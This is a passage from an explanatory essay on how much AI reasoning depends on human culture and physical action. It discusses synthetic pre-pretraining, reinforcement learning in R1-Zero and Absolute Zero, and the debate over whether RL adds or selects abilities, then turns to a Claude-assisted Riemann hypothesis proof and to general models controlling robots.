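A later test by Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, was much less favourable. They first reproduced a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity from training on cellular automata before text. When they changed only the size of the random starting values in one part of the network, the model trained without automata improved by 9 percent and the other model's advantage disappeared. With the total amount of computing fixed, no kind of artificial data beat using all of it on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens many times. The models also forgot the artificial patterns once they moved on to text.

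Stern and colleagues found that an extra first stage of training helped models that then saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much as a child gets. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. A learner that gets few words may therefore gain from already having some structure, as children may have from evolution. But the gain was tiny. On a set of 22 tests where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score, training on brackets first raised the score from 0.024 to 0.032 for the models with 50 million tokens.

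Training data made from cellular automata or brackets reflects little human culture beyond the choice of program. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) also uses naturally occurring protein sequences and music composed by people, and the music reflects more culture. All these models later trained on human text or code, so their results do not show how far a language model could get without it.

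### R1-Zero and Absolute Zero

Reinforcement learning after pretraining has had much larger effects. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers gave a pretrained model problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

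On the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for American high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". Nobody had shown it how to do this during that stage, but its pretraining text contained many examples of people doing so. People had also written the problems. Guo and colleagues credit pretrained models with "substantial potential for complex reasoning", and they think this kind of training unlocks it.

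*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also used no problems written by people. Its model makes up puzzles about short computer programs and then solves them. Each puzzle leaves out a program, its input or its output, and the model has to supply the missing part. The programming language Python checks the answer. The model's reward for setting a valid puzzle is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, so a puzzle it solves one time in four gets 0.75. A puzzle it always or never solves gets nothing. The model started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

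Although the puzzles were about code, practice with them also improved mathematics. One version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rose from an average of 27.5 to 38.4 percent on six mathematics tests, and a version with more training on code rose from 23.9 to 39.1. But the "zero" describes only the training after pretraining. The same procedure raised a Llama model of similar size from 3.4 to only 6.8 percent. How much a model gained from its own puzzles evidently depended heavily on what it had already learned.

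### Adding reasoning or selecting it

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new reasoning abilities or only makes it better at choosing from what it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

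Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. Afterwards, it has a 90 percent chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second.

| Attempts at each problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far better to use, but the original model can solve more problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On one set of science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions also tended to be ones that the original models were already fairly likely to produce. In these experiments,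 training by trial did not extend the range of problems a model could solve, but learning from a stronger model's written solutions did, and a model trained that way did better than its original at any number of attempts.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes be right by luck. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts.

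Luck cannot be the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems that an original model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

A more basic limit of the training method is that the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because no attempt is better than the group's average. With a success rate of one in 10,000 and eight attempts per problem, fewer than one group in a thousand will contain a success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five models. They then had a teacher model write out solutions to 20 problems at the edge of what each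 model could do, trained the model on these, and applied reinforcement learning again. This resembles Vygotsky's idea of teaching just beyond what a learner can do alone. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above where it had started.

Experiments with invented skills are easier to interpret, because researchers control what the model has already learned. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, f and g, but never the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and it could also combine skills in new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports that models combined skills in new ways, but only if they already had the separate skills.

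Other results are less encouraging. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts. It did not help a model that could do each part but had never seen the parts combined. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most cases that required a new strategy.

Qu offers a way to reconcile these findings. A model that sometimes produces a full solution can learn to do so reliably. A model that has only the parts can learn to combine them if it occasionally produces a full solution by chance or sees a few examples. A model that lacks the parts needs to be taught them. Qu's tests on three small models support the second claim, because models that had mastered every part still failed to improve when they never produced a full solution in training.

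The distinction between adding an ability and selecting an existing one is also less sharp than it sounds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the original model would never show it, even with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives every text some probability unless its users exclude unlikely tokens. By that standard, even a network with random weights can already prove any theorem that has a written proof. Before training, AlphaZero's network could have played 40 excellent chess moves in a row by chance. With about 30 legal moves each time, the odds were roughly one in 10⁵⁹, so nobody would say that training merely selected the ability.

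How rare successes were before training matters in practice. In most of these experiments, reinforcement learning made occasional successes regular, and it sometimes produced a short new combination. However, the models were small, with at most 32 billion weights in the main comparisons. Current models may be less limited, and some have found proofs that no one had written before.

### Learning without human data

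David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that training on human data will soon bring little further progress. They expect future systems to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results. They also point out that a culture passes on its mistakes. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits, and could correct this only by testing its ideas against the world.

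That is a good reason for systems to learn from experiment as well as from inherited human knowledge, but Silver and Sutton's main example relied on both. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more. Silver and Sutton also leave people a role in setting goals. For example, a user who wanted to get fitter might have a system whose reward depended on heart rate, sleep and steps.

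Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls artificial training data "a big mistake", because any program that generates it represents a far simpler world than the real one. Javed adds that people still have to decide which artificial data are good. Yet Sutton expects that people will copy a capable robot's learning into the next one rather than have each start from scratch, which would also be a form of inheritance, and a more complete one than a parent can pass on to a child.

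Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, may be the most impressive result outside board games so far. It learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without watching anyone play. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood and make a series of tools, using each to obtain the next. Dreamer practised partly by predicting what its actions would lead to, using a model of the game that it had learned from its own play. But it earned a reward at each of 12 steps chosen by people who knew the game.

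| Learner | Human examples | What people still chose |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | About 30 million positions | The rules and the search method |
| AlphaZero | None | The rules and the search method |
| Mordatch and Abbeel's agents | None | The tasks, the shared reward and the pressure to use few symbols |
| Dreamer | None | The game and 12 rewarded steps |
| Models that start on cellular automata | None at first, then ordinary text or code | The kind of grid and which sequences to keep |
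| R1-Zero | Trillions of tokens of text | The problems and their answers |
| Absolute Zero | Trillions of tokens of text | The types of puzzle and the reward for setting them |

Only AlphaZero, Dreamer and the signalling agents learned entirely without human examples, and none of them can discuss an ordinary problem in words. Much of what a child finds rewarding is inborn, so a fixed reward is not in itself a cultural input. A well-designed task is closer to being one, as with chess, which players shaped over centuries into a game that is hard but learnable. Similarly, a researcher who rewards the steps towards a diamond in Minecraft is doing part of a teacher's job.

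Some researchers have tried to remove this help by building agents that set their own goals out of something like curiosity. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* reported in 2022 that these agents' goals were mostly very concrete, such as making what they see match a particular image, and seldom went beyond effects they had already experienced. It therefore argued that such agents should learn from human culture.

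## What models in use show

The models in use at the end of 2026 combine the kinds of learning that those experiments kept separate. Developers train them on human writing and pictures, then by trial and error, and connect them to tools such as programs that run code. These models can do far more than the small networks in the experiments, but it is harder to tell which part of their training is responsible for their abilities.

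### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many, so only an argument covering all of them could prove the hypothesis.

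Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check fails if a step doesn't follow from earlier ones, so fluent wording doesn't help. People still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem and adds no hidden assumptions. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that a day later the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has since confirmed both the proof and a 76,000-line version with separate computer checks.

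EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) reports that Alpöge's note begins "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes a fuller description, in which Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is correct either way, but only Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, can say exactly who contributed what. His guidance may have mattered a good deal, because Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, although the attempt produced a new result about the zeta function that extended earlier mathematicians' ideas. The models may also have improved by November.

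Even if Alpöge contributed half the ideas, the proof rules out the claim that a system built mainly on human text cannot reason at a high level. Claude could not have retrieved the proof from its training text, because nobody had written one. It may only have recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and Riemann's own work on the zeta function started from Euler's. The case also doesn't depend on one gifted human partner. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

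The proof also fits the view that advanced reasoning depends on culture. Claude started with the definitions and theorems that mathematicians had built up over centuries, as any human who proved the hypothesis would have done. The proof is harder to reconcile with Piaget's view that mathematics grows out of handling and arranging things, because Claude never did either. Piaget's defenders could reasonably answer that the people who invented arithmetic did, and that Claude inherited what they learned. But they would then have to accept that one learner can benefit from another's actions by reading about them.

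Models' results in mathematics don't refute Sutton's version of the argument from action, because he had already set mathematics apart as a subject whose consequences one can compute. Writing a proof in Lean also involves action, since the writer submits a step, gets an error message if it fails, and tries again, much as a child tries a block in a hole.

### General models in a robot's body

Physical tasks are a better test of what a model lacks by not having a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten tasks five times each, in a new scene every time, then tried each task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

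The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

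Before each scored attempt, the testers deleted everything from the practice except the files the model had written. A model that had found out how to grip a box could use that discovery only by reading its own notes or running its own code. The models therefore carried what they learned from acting into later attempts in writing. Similarly, Lampinen's network had learned to experiment from records of an expert program's experiments.

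Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2 percent of the time on average, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a firm that ranks robot-control systems, places GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every system designed specifically for robots. It also reports that robots remain slow and most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

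Much of this success depends on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. GPT-6 Astra could specify exactly where a gripper should go, but other software calculated the joint angles, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). With this arrangement, it put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, adds that it had to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement.

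A baby spends months learning to reach, balance and adjust its grip. Engineers can supply some of that skill as separate software, and the model does best on the parts of a task that are easiest to put into words. This suggests that skill in moving is often what a learner misses by not acting, as it was for the babies who had learned to avoid a drop when crawling but then tried to walk off one.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a similar division between four general models and Paimon, a system made for robots. The general models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. Its training text must have included many sentences about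 pots with handles, so it probably had the knowledge but failed to use it until it was told to.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics 2.5 to control robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it a vision-language-action model, meaning it takes in camera images and written instructions and outputs movements. According to Williams, Google researchers made the first such model in 2023. They took a language model that could already process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it could turn a picture and a request into a position and rotation for the gripper. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on the original Gemini Robotics describes a similar method with thousands of hours of demonstrations.

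The demonstrations usually come from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a robotics expert explains that somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. So the model has physical data, but it learns mostly by imitating someone else's actions. Unlike a baby watching its mother, it gets a record of the exact commands that produced each movement. The demonstrations are also cultural input, because people made them to pass on a technique.

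In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a trial with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of mixed bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a success rate of 96 percent. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) says that one model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The company did not give the number of attempts, and 48 successes out of 50 would be much weaker evidence than 4,800 out of 5,000. The figure is also not comparable with Astra's 61 percent, because the factory robot repeated one kind of job, while Astra was tested on ten different jobs after a little practice.

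### Why success does not reveal its cause

GPT-6.2 Astra does not learn from reading alone, so we can't conclude that reading alone taught it to play a toy piano with a robot's hands. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on connecting such models to robots, notes that people still call them language models although they now work with more than language. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers and users intend). Outsiders can't tell from these terms how many pictures or videos the model was trained on, or what it practised.

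Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra was also unusually good at operating a computer through its screen and at building three-dimensional models. A system learns from its own actions, even without touching anything, when it clicks on a shape, sees it turn and is rewarded for the finished model. Such practice might explain much of Astra's skill with robots. 机器之心 says that the model needed no special robot training, but a press report cannot establish what training data OpenAI used.

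The failures are just as hard to interpret. No model could load the washing machine, perhaps because none had ever felt cloth, or perhaps because the simulated fingers were too clumsy, the camera showed too little, or the models reacted too slowly. Testers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. In the comparison that included the cooking pot, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier moves, but in only two without it. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. The model needed a memory of the last few minutes, but someone who saw only those failures might have blamed a lack of physical experience.

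Experiments in which researchers choose the training data are still better evidence of what models can learn from text. Chinchilla learned only from text, so its success at the small game with coloured objects shows something about learning from text that Astra's success with an abacus cannot. However, Chinchilla is a far weaker model than Astra.

A system with mixed training can still show that an ability doesn't require something the system never had. Claude has no body of its own, has never been hungry and did not grow up in a family, so a learner can reach the highest level of mathematics without any of these. This argument doesn't work for pictures or reinforcement learning, because Claude's training included both. The argument also doesn't show that a human child could do without a body or a family, since a child has a different brain and hears far fewer words than Claude was trained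 on.

Success also doesn't show that these systems learned as people do. A toddler can usually put a sock in a washing machine years before he can add two numbers on an abacus. Astra added perfectly but never got a sock into the machine. Better simulated hands might narrow that gap, but they would not explain why the model mastered addition so long before household tasks. That order makes more sense if how easily a model learns a task depends on what people have written down and what a computer can check.

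### More hypotheses than tests

In most sciences, a model could help people produce ideas faster than they can test them. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests eight, so its backlog of untested hypotheses grows by two a month. If AI helps it have 15 ideas and test ten, the backlog grows by five a month, even though the laboratory tests more. A longer backlog would not show that the extra hypotheses were any good, because random guesses would lengthen it too.

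Still, a backlog of this kind would fit the view that contact with the world matters more for checking a conclusion than for reaching one. A model can propose that a certain protein slows a disease after reading what others have found, but somebody has to test it in a lab. In mathematics a computer can do the checking, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly there.

Over a longer period, checking and reasoning are harder to separate. When an experiment fails, a good scientist changes her idea of which explanations are worth considering, which improves her next hypothesis. Without experiments, both people and models would keep passing on old mistakes, as Silver and Sutton warn. This is a strong argument that a scientific community needs contact with the world, but a much weaker one that every reasoner in it does, because a theorist can learn from a colleague's failed experiment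 by reading the report.

Theorists have also spent their lives handling physical objects, so we can't tell from their success how well a reasoner without that experience would do. To find out, researchers could give a model and a group of experienced biologists the same published results, ask each for hypotheses, and have a laboratory test them without knowing which came from the model. If the model's hypotheses failed more often, the researchers could give it the biologists' laboratory notebooks and see whether the difference disappeared.
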